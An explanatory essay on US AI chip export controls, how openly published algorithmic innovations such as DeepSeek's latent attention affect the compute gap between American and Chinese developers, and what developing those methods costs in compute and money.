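# Open-source AI innovations, closed frontier models and the reach of chip export controls

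## Open and closed developers, algorithmic progress and the chip controls

US export controls on AI chips are licensing rules that limit which advanced processors Chinese companies can buy and, since November 2026, how much computing power they can rent in other countries. The rules matter because developing, training and running a capable AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Algorithmic innovation weakens their effect, because a change in a model's architecture, training, data handling or software can give the same capability for less compute. Developers who give their models away have published many such changes. Several of these developers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (GLM). The leading American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to their best models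 and keep the details private.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory learns to train a model for a third of the usual compute and publishes the method. The laboratory can now do more with its limited supply of chips, but an American competitor with ten times as many chips can use the method too. Who comes out ahead depends on how developers use chips, what the laboratory published, and what the controls are for.

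### What the chips do

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model in small pieces called tokens. The model predicts the next token at each step, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Nearly all the computation is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers, which AI chips do in parallel.

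Developers measure a training run by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A common rule of thumb is that a plain model's total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6e24 FLOP (a 6 followed by 24 zeros). If each chip sustains 4e14 FLOP per second, a round figure for a modern data-centre chip, 2,000 chips finish the run in about 87 days. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, so the speed of their memory and of the links between them matters as well as their arithmetic speed.

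Post-training turns the raw text predictor into a useful model. The developer trains it further on examples of good answers, and rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Much of the chips' time goes into generating attempts for the software to grade. Distillation also happens mostly in post-training. It trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which transfers capability but not the method that produced it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects US companies' efforts against unauthorised distillation to affect post-training for intermediate releases, and limits on rented compute to affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

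Inference means running a trained model. Each token takes only about two FLOP per parameter, but every request requires more computation, so a popular model needs large numbers of chips for as long as people use it. These chips need not be the best available. Chinese companies had already begun to run models on Huawei's processors while they still preferred Nvidia's for training, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

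### Three things called "open"

"Open" can refer to published papers, code or weights, which disclose different things. A paper describes a method, sometimes in enough detail for a competent team to repeat it. Code shows how the developer implemented the method, which can save another team months of engineering. Anyone who downloads the weights of a finished model can run it, modify it or distil from it. They can also see its architecture, which is needed to run it. The weights do not reveal the training data, the order in which the developer used it, or the experiments that failed.

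Commentary on the chip controls often fails to distinguish between these. The American Action Forum's *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership*, a policy paper prompted by the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, says that open-source models make both "their architecture and training data accessible". Many developers, however, release weights without any training data.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. An open developer publishes its models' weights and describes its methods in enough detail for others to copy. A closed frontier model is among the most capable of its time, and its developer publishes neither weights nor methods. A company can be open about some of its work and closed about the rest. Google's researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind almost every current language model, in 2017, and Google sells closed models built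 on it. A developer known for openness can likewise release a model without disclosing how it assembled the training data. Whether a method is published matters more to the spread of know-how than whether its developer is considered open, because a competitor with plenty of chips has little use for a weaker model's weights but may benefit greatly from the technique that lowered its cost.

### Measuring an algorithmic gain

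Researchers express the value of such a trick as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the old method to match the new one:

compute-equivalent gain = C_old / C_new, at equal performance

C_old is the compute the old method needs to reach a given level of performance, and C_new is the compute the new method needs to reach it. If the old method took 6e24 FLOP and the new one takes 2e24, the gain is 3. In the example above, the run falls from 87 days to 29 on the same 2,000 chips.

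The number means little unless the conditions of measurement are stated. It depends on the performance test, since a method may help with mathematics but not translation. It also depends on the stage, since a change that reduces the compute needed for inference may not reduce the compute needed for pre-training. Counting FLOP also misses methods that save memory or reduce traffic between chips. Finally, the gain can be scale-dependent, meaning that it varies with the size of the run. A method that gives a factor of 3 at 2e24 FLOP might give a factor of 5 at ten times that scale, or no gain.

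A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency has two effects at once. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given capability, because a model that used to take 6e24 FLOP now takes only 2e24. This shortens the capability lag, the time one group of models takes to match what another group could already do, at least for capabilities that already exist. The performance effect moves the frontier, because a developer who already had 6e24 FLOP can now build a model that would have taken 1.8e25, provided that the gain holds at the larger scale.

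### The US chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It controlled advanced computing chips and computers that contain them, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, in *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, said the rule was meant to restrict China's ability to obtain such chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors.

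On 17 October 2023 BIS released two revisions that it said reinforced the 2022 controls on chips "critical for military advantage". The chip revision took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). It replaced the 2022 rule's test of interconnect speed (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others) with a test of performance density (roughly, computing performance per unit of chip area). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the revision also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties. From 17 November the licence requirement also depended on where a company was headquartered, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence just as its parent did. BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this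 still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026). In December 2024 BIS added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers package with AI chips, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* sets out the terms.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a far broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, capped exports to many countries and exempted eighteen allies and partners. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) reported. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the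 rule and planned to rescind it, but kept the older controls on China, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The formal rescission came only in November 2026 and also ended the control on model weights.

The United States then loosened its policy on chip sales to China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the country would allow exports of Nvidia's H200, and BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2026, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. Under it, BIS reviews applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips case by case instead of presuming denial. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP, the bureau's measure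 of computing power) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and an independent US laboratory has to test the chips before they leave. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received for use in the United States. The easing covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres anywhere else.

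None of this made clear how the controls applied to a Chinese company that owns no chips and rents time on someone else's. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access, intended to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

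Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad, because a change to a prohibited use counts as a transfer. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold must obtain permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Data centres that provide the compute only for commercial recommendation systems are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement. Separately, most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever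 their use, unless the recipient is headquartered in the US.

The legal basis for restricting remote access is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked this authority, and that Congress has not passed the bill.

### The argument and its rival

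One line of reasoning holds that the controls can survive all this published research. It has four premises:

1. Important algorithmic innovations come from open developers.
2. Closed developers can adopt these innovations, and do.
3. Developers with more compute gain at least as much from them as developers with less.
4. The controls aim at a relative lead, and do not aim to deny China any fixed capability.

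Therefore open innovation does not erase the lead.

Premise 2 describes feedback, in which closed developers adopt innovations that open developers or academics published first. The argument depends mostly on premise 3. If a published method multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, the compute gap, which is the ratio of one developer's or country's compute to another's, does not change. If the gain grows with scale, the method favours developers with more chips, and if the gain shrinks with scale, it favours those with fewer. The argument depends less on premise 1 than it seems to, because if that premise were false, open innovation would pose little threat to the lead and the conclusion would still hold.

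The argument makes two unstated assumptions. First, it equates open developers with China and closed developers with the United States. BIS's rules depend on headquarters, destination and end use, so they restrict a closed Chinese developer but not an open American one. Second, it assumes that the controls hold down Chinese compute. The less effective they are, the smaller the gap there is to preserve. The argument also leaves out most of what counts as spillover, the movement of know-how from the developer that paid for it to another. Closed developers' discoveries spread too, and each one that reaches a Chinese laboratory removes an advantage that chips alone would not replace.

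The official record is mixed on the fourth premise. The January 2026 rule fits it well. BIS cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and says the conditions on H200 sales are meant to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The cap, set at half of US shipments, is itself a ratio. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman welcomed the November 2026 rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race". But the 2022 and 2023 rules concern chips for military use, and the stated purpose of the November rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes it, is to prevent foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US security. That reads like an aim to deny compute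 rather than to stay ahead, since a country can be well behind and still have enough compute to be dangerous.

The rival argument starts from the access effect. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for any given capability, so a limit on chips can only delay China in reaching it. At the rate assumed earlier, the roughly 750 chips at the threshold of the November rule would need about 231 days for a run of 6e24 FLOP. After a threefold gain in efficiency, the same chips would produce an equally good model in 77 days. The American Action Forum argued along these lines when it took R1 as proof that developers can get round the controls by optimising the chips they have and building on open models. It also claimed that DeepSeek used no export-controlled chips, but the argument does not depend on that claim, since a strong model trained on fewer controlled chips would also support it.

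A second strand holds that scarcity itself speeds up the search for efficiency, which would shorten the delay the controls impose. This is harder to establish, because nobody can observe how inventive the same laboratories would have been with all the chips they wanted. It is also easy to confuse with a different claim, that scarcity speeds up the replacement of American hardware. Jordamøn (2026) makes that claim in *Two Can Play at That Game*, arguing that Chinese planners learned from each reversal in Washington that access to American chips was unreliable, and so invested in domestic ones. China would have invested some of that money anyway. The $47.5 billion semiconductor fund that Jordamøn cites is the country's third, and its policy of building a domestic industry is older than the controls.

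Chip controls can also succeed even if they only delay China. Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI, so a government that wanted a two-year delay and got it would not have failed.

Much of the rival argument can be true alongside the first one. A single published method may let a Chinese laboratory match last year's American models on rented chips while an American company uses it to build a better one. The arguments conflict over premise 3, since a method developed because chips were scarce might help only those who are short of chips, and over premise 4. An official who worries about market share or general technological leadership can accept cheaper Chinese models as long as American ones stay ahead. But if the concern is a model good enough to help design a weapon, the date on which China can train it matters regardless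 of the American lead, and every gain in efficiency brings that date closer.

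## Where algorithmic innovations come from and what they cost to find

One way to test whether important innovations come from open developers is to count them. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training methods and estimated the compute researchers had used to develop each one. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wanted to know how limits on compute would affect algorithmic research. His list also records the country and sector each method came from, so it can be used to study the origins of innovations too.

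### Barnett's 36 methods

Barnett began with two open-weight models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They were among the most capable open models when they came out, and their developers had described the training at length. Llama 3 descends from two earlier Llama models and DeepSeek-V3 from DeepSeek-V2, so he covered all five. He listed methods the developers had used, including ones that other researchers rarely cite. He also included methods that had only inspired a change, if the developers credited them.

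He then read the paper that introduced each method and estimated the total FLOP used to train every model for the paper, including ablations, which are runs that change or remove one component to see what it contributes. He also estimated the combined speed of the researchers' chips in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second. For the transformer, he estimated 4e19 FLOP and about 85 TFLOP/s, the speed of one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100 is rated at about 1,000 TFLOP/s. Many papers disclose too little to make both estimates, and 13 of the 36 entries have no hardware figure, including all five methods that DeepSeek developed.

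Barnett's appendix attributes 29 of the methods to industry and 7 to academia. American companies or universities contributed to 24 of them, including one developed with British researchers and one with French researchers. Of the rest, six come from China, three from Britain, and one each from Canada, Germany and Singapore.

The Chinese figure probably overstates China's contribution. Barnett points out that developers tend to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 methods he found in DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's own. Two of those five follow up other methods on the list. DeepSeek validated fill-in-the-middle training, which OpenAI introduced, and made its own version of multi-token prediction, which Meta had published eight months earlier. The sixth Chinese method is rotary position embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text and comes from the Shenzhen company Zhuiyi. It is the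 only Chinese method among the 24 in Llama 3.

### Open developers, closed developers and everyone else

Barnett does not record who employed the researchers. Sorting the entries by employer at the time of publication gives this division:

| Originator | Methods | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Open developers | 11 | Meta (6), DeepSeek (5) |
| Closed developers that published | 8 | Google, including DeepMind (7), OpenAI (1) |
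| Academic groups | 7 | Universities in the US, Britain and Germany |
| Other companies | 10 | Nvidia (3), Microsoft (3), Graphcore, ServiceNow, Sea and Zhuiyi (1 each) |

A few of these assignments are debatable. Researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and the University of Washington jointly wrote one of the six papers credited to Meta. The ten methods from other companies fit neither group well. These companies published their methods, often with code, but most were not competing to build the best language model. Nvidia and Graphcore make chips, for example, and ServiceNow sells business software. If Microsoft and Nvidia count as closed, the closed group grows to 14.

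Either way, open developers supplied less than a third of the methods, and even that share depends on whose models Barnett examined. Meta and DeepSeek trained the two models, and nine of the eleven methods credited to them were developed by the same company that used them. The other two, multi-token prediction and an 8-bit arithmetic method, came from Meta and were used in DeepSeek-V3. The nine still belong on the list, because a method is still an innovation when its inventor is the first to use it. But a list drawn from Google's models would presumably contain more of Google's methods and fewer of DeepSeek's.

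Counting innovations also gives the transformer the same weight as DeepSeek's validation of a training technique that someone else invented. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, puts the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 10 to 50 in large models. Three smaller improvements that he tested together on a small model gave about 3.5. Growth in compute may account for most of the progress that researchers have attributed to a steady stream of new methods, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). If so, a handful of inventions matter far more than the rest. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI lists modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (formulas that predict performance from compute) and reasoning models among the most notable inventions. It credits all of them to Google and OpenAI, which have some of the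 largest compute budgets. Epoch AI acknowledges that these inventions may not have needed much compute, but finds it telling that companies with a lot of compute made them anyway.

The first premise is therefore wrong about published pre-training methods in general. Most came from outside the open developers, and the most valuable came from Google when it was publishing freely. This barely weakens the argument about the controls, which never depended much on that premise. Even DeepSeek-V3 used seven methods from American originators and six from Chinese ones.

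### What closed developers no longer publish

Every method in Barnett's catalogue is public, because he could only find what developers cite. He acknowledges that this misses whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed and kept private. Anthropic does not appear in the list, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "every frontier AI company regularly discovers many" such efficiency gains, in a passage Josephson quotes. Amodei says most of them improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. He has a commercial interest in the controls and offered no list, but his claim is hard to dismiss because companies like his spend billions of dollars a year on research.

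The dates in the catalogue are consistent with a decline in publication. The last method from Google or OpenAI dates from May 2023. Of the twelve later entries, eight are from 2024, and all eight come from DeepSeek, Meta or an academic group. This is weak evidence on its own, because developers can use their own new methods at once but need time to adopt other people's. The latest entries would therefore lean towards DeepSeek and Meta even if Google had published as much as ever.

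OpenAI's own reports are a clearer sign. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the number of training tokens and the compute used. Its technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, withheld the architecture, size, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that scaling laws for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards successful attempts, are still largely unpublished, and that figures for training compute since 2024 are scarce. This evidence doesn't measure how many methods the closed companies withhold, and they may still publish some research while keeping the details of their products secret.

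As closed developers publish less, a count of where innovations originate increasingly measures who publishes them. If Google found a method in 2023 and did not publish it, and DeepSeek found it independently and published it in 2024, the catalogue would credit DeepSeek. The open developers' share would rise without any change in who was inventing what. DeepSeek's publication would also narrow the American lead, because it would help every competitor that lacked the method but not a closed company that already had it.

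Developers known for open models are changing their release practices too. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Alibaba released most of its models but had kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Meta seemed to be backing away from open weights, though it said it would eventually offer open versions of its next models. These decisions concern weights rather than methods, but they make it risky to assume that a developer that was open in 2024 will stay open.

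The catalogue also covers little work on data. Four of its 36 entries concern data and tokenisation, and two of those are ways of splitting text into tokens. Yet most progress in software might come from better training data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Even open developers often keep their data work private, so much of open models' performance may come from work that Barnett could not count.

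### What a published method cost to develop

Nine of the 36 methods took negligible FLOP to develop. Most of these rearrange a computation without changing its result, so researchers can test them with a few steps of training. These tests may still need many chips for a short time. Nvidia's 2021 work on splitting large models across many processors used hardware as fast as about 480 H100s combined, although its total FLOP was negligible.

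For the other 27, the FLOP used per method grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed grew 2.14-fold a year, but performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold, so the researchers were spending more money as well as getting more from each dollar. Their experiments still grew more slowly than the largest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At that rate, a typical published innovation would need less compute relative to a frontier model each year.

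Barnett then imagined that a regulator had capped each research group's compute. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have excluded about half of the methods, as would a cap at the speed of eight H100 chips. He concluded that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The claim of "half" needs context because the 36 methods in his appendix span ten years, and the early ones used little compute. By his count, 15 of the 36 used more than 2e21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's total. All eight methods from 2024 did, so a cap at that level would have excluded all of them. Only 23 entries have a hardware figure, and nine of those exceed eight H100s. The two caps exclude mostly different methods, so applying both would leave 14 of the 36.

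After discussing the caps, Barnett argued that chip export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because the hardware those states already have is probably enough for current research. Chinese laboratories have far more than eight H100s, so his conclusion depends on whether developing the methods takes more compute than they have, not on the exact effect of the caps.

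Judging by the published experiments, the roughly 750 chips at the threshold of the November 2026 rule provide more than enough compute to find such innovations. If each chip sustained 4e14 FLOP per second, the round figure used earlier, they could run all five DeepSeek entries, about 5.4e23 FLOP in total, in three weeks. Meta's multi-token prediction, which used the most compute in the catalogue at 3.85e23 FLOP, would take the same chips about 15 days. DeepSeek published all five methods more than a year after the first controls took effect, which is evidence that a Chinese company could still innovate under the rules of the time.

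### Failed runs and tests at scale

Barnett counted only the published experiments, leaving out failed attempts, early exploration and the earlier research each paper built on. He therefore calls his figures a lower bound on the compute actually used. He adds that the compute required could have been lower than his figures, since researchers with fewer chips would run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner.

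The Allen Institute for AI has disclosed all the chip time that went into Olmo 3, its family of open models. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that failed runs, ablations and other experiments took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82.2%, up from about half in the team's earlier models. The share was 68.5% in pre-training and over 91% in every post-training stage, because the final runs there are short and the developers try many variants first.

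Failed runs may account for only a small part of development compute. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that the speech model Moshi had 1,472 failed runs, which together used about a tenth of its development compute. Only four of them took more than one GPU-year. Another tenth went to 80 ablation runs.

Olmo's ratio is for building a whole model, so applying it to a single method is guesswork. As a rough allowance, suppose that DeepSeek's published experiments used a fifth of the compute needed to develop its five methods. The total would rise to 2.7e24 FLOP, or about 104 days on 750 chips. That is still less than DeepSeek-V3's training compute, which was 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, or about 4e24 FLOP at the same speed per chip. An allowance of this size does not overturn Barnett's inference for a company like DeepSeek, but it would matter more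 to a university or a start-up.

Testing at scale is a harder problem. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and only some of the papers in the catalogue include a large test. For this reason, Josephson reaches the opposite conclusion from Barnett. In his view, the largest gains appear only with a lot of compute, so export restrictions will slow progress by making the methods behind them harder to discover and validate. His example is multi-query attention, which saves memory. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious constraint, and its value became clear only as models grew.

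Josephson's evidence is stronger on validating new methods than on discovering them. His team ran its experiments on a model of about 165 million parameters, so it relied heavily on the literature to sort methods into those that need scale and those that don't. His leading example of a method that needs scale is the transformer, but Barnett estimates that Google's researchers developed it with 4e19 FLOP on a single machine. Josephson also says the restrictions will hinder breakthroughs like those behind DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek made those breakthroughs while the restrictions were in force. A company short of chips may lack the computing power to confirm that a promising method will work at scale before it commits months of its chip supply to a training run.

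Josephson also reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few groups can run truly large ones. Josephson replies that "small" now means dozens or hundreds of H100s at the leading companies. That is more than most universities have, but well within the reach of a large Chinese developer.

The catalogue omits post-training methods, and nobody has yet made a comparable list of them. Barnett noted that post-training generally used much less compute than pre-training, so its methods might also take less compute to develop, but he warned that this might not last. Morrison and colleagues found that post-training the reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 model used 17 times as much energy as post-training the ordinary version. Most of that energy went into generating attempts, and every experiment in this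 kind of training has to generate its own, so new post-training methods may take more compute to find than one would expect from the catalogue.

Even within pre-training, Barnett expected the computing resources needed to reach the caps. If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will need hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and the median total, excluding negligible cases, will be 1e24 FLOP. He thought limits at those levels might slow progress, though they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. A thousand H100s is more than the roughly 750 that a data centre abroad may provide to Chinese companies without a licence under the November 2026 rule. Companies with large clusters of their own could do the work at home. Smaller Chinese groups that depend on rented chips would be limited first if the trend holds, which is uncertain because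 it is based on only 36 data points.

### What AI companies spend on experiments

Company accounts approach the question from the other end. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with the cost of training the models they released:

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
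|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' FLOP, a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and assumptions about how busy the chips were. Epoch AI based the OpenAI figure on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024. Those documents included projections for the last quarter, and Epoch AI had to guess over how many years OpenAI spread its research costs.

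The rest of the money went on experiments of various sizes, synthetic training data and models that the companies never released. Only some of that went toward finding new methods. All of this would also make up a smaller share of FLOP than of spending, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

With those reservations, the sums are far larger than Barnett's catalogue would suggest. At Denain and Wu's prices and rates of chip use for pre-training, the published experiments behind DeepSeek's five methods would have cost between $650,000 and $3 million. Z.ai spent about $189 million in one year on compute other than final runs. These are different companies, and Z.ai was building entire models, but the gap is so large that it is hard to treat the cost of a paper's experiments as the real cost of staying competitive in research.

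Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's share for final runs fits this, although it falls to 12.2% when its video models are excluded, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. A company that reads about a method evidently still has to make it work with its own data, model and chips, though three companies are too few to tell how much work the reading saves.

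None of this proves the spending was necessary. OpenAI may run thousands of experiments because it can afford to, and its budget has kept growing. Its spending on R&D compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A company with a twentieth of the money might choose its experiments more carefully, so its disadvantage might be smaller than the ratio implies. Epoch AI suggests that scarcity also makes companies more willing to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute, because they lose less from a failed run than a frontier developer would. It still thinks companies with more compute will probably find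 new methods faster, partly because they can pay for the best researchers.

### Researchers in place of chips

How much a laboratory loses from a shortage of chips depends on how well good researchers can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. If it is above 1, each can largely replace the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other.

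Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries in that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute, and got an elasticity of 2.58. They then allowed for the growth of the models. Experiments close to the size of the best model cost more each year, and companies may need a certain number of them whatever the cost. On that assumption, the elasticity was -0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

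A made-up case shows how much rides on the choice. Suppose that two laboratories employ equally many researchers and aim at models of the same size, but one has a tenth of the other's research compute. Suppose also that compute makes up two-thirds of the larger laboratory's research budget, close to the weight given to it in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The standard formula that Whitfill and Wu use then gives the following:

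| Elasticity of substitution | Smaller laboratory's research effort, relative to the larger one | Researchers needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 32% | 4.5 times as many |
| 1 | 22% | 100 times as many |
| 0 | 10% | no number is enough |

A determined government could make up for a shortage of computing power by hiring more researchers if the elasticity of substitution between the two is 2.58, but not if it is zero. A laboratory with less computing power could avoid much of the disadvantage by aiming at smaller models, because it could then test its methods at the size it meant to use. Those methods might be less useful to anyone building larger models.

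The data are not enough to establish which row is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The higher estimate also dropped to 0.89 when they changed how they measured the price of compute, which would make research staff and compute complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, describe those findings as inconclusive. They suggest that companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

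Modellers meanwhile make different assumptions about how algorithmic progress depends on compute and researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes it depend on experimental compute alone, which is accurate only if the supply of researchers isn't limiting progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of about 0.83, only slightly below 1. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up software progress by at most a factor of about 30.

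Barnett's inference is most reliable for inventing a method and testing it in small models, which a well-funded Chinese laboratory can do with the chips it has. It is much less reliable for finding out which of many methods still work in a large model, where the biggest budgets seem to go. The controls could therefore have little effect on China's output of published ideas but still slow its laboratories in turning them into better models.

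Automation is also changing how far researchers can substitute for chips, because models that do part of a researcher's job need chips to run. A laboratory short of compute for experiments will therefore be short of automated researchers too. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). No company has published how much of its research budget goes to running models this way.

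## How the main openly published methods save compute

Some published methods reduce the arithmetic in a training run. Others reduce the memory a model takes up, the traffic between chips or the computation needed to run the finished model. A laboratory can have too little capacity for one of these and enough for the rest.

### Latent attention: a smaller memory for each token

A transformer is a stack of layers. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 61 of them. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw on the tokens before it. The model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current token's query by the key of each earlier token, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. Many units called heads do this in parallel, each with its own parameters. DeepSeek-V3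 has 128 heads per layer, and each key and value is 128 numbers long.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as it goes. The software therefore stores them, in what engineers call the key-value cache. With standard attention, DeepSeek-V3 would have to store this many numbers per token and layer:

2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768

That makes about 4 megabytes per token across the 61 layers, at two bytes per number. The cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest the model accepts, would take up 512 gigabytes, more than the memory of six H800 chips. The chips must also reread the cache for every new token, so memory often limits inference before arithmetic does. A smaller cache lets the same chips serve more users or handle longer texts.

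Google researchers found two ways to shrink the key-value cache, both described in *Key, Value, Compress* (2025). In multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer proposed in 2019, all the heads share one key and one value. In grouped-query attention, from 2023, each group of heads shares a pair. Sharing leaves the heads with fewer distinct keys and values, and *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) notes that multi-query attention loses quality.

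DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. The method compresses the keys and values that a model caches for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each layer multiplies the 7,168 numbers that represent a token by a learned matrix to produce a latent vector of only 512 numbers. Other learned matrices can expand this vector into separate keys and values for all 128 heads, so the cache holds only the latent vector. Training adjusts the matrices so that the vector preserves what the heads need.

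During inference the software can even skip the expansion. If c is a stored latent vector, W the matrix that expands it into a key, and q the current query, then

q · (W c) = (Wᵀ q) · c

The software transforms the new query and compares it directly with the stored vectors, without rebuilding thousands of old keys. Rotary position embedding would prevent this, because it rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. DeepSeek therefore keeps position in a separate key of 64 numbers, which all the heads share. For each token, each layer's cache then holds 576 numbers, 512 for the stored vector and 64 for the position key.

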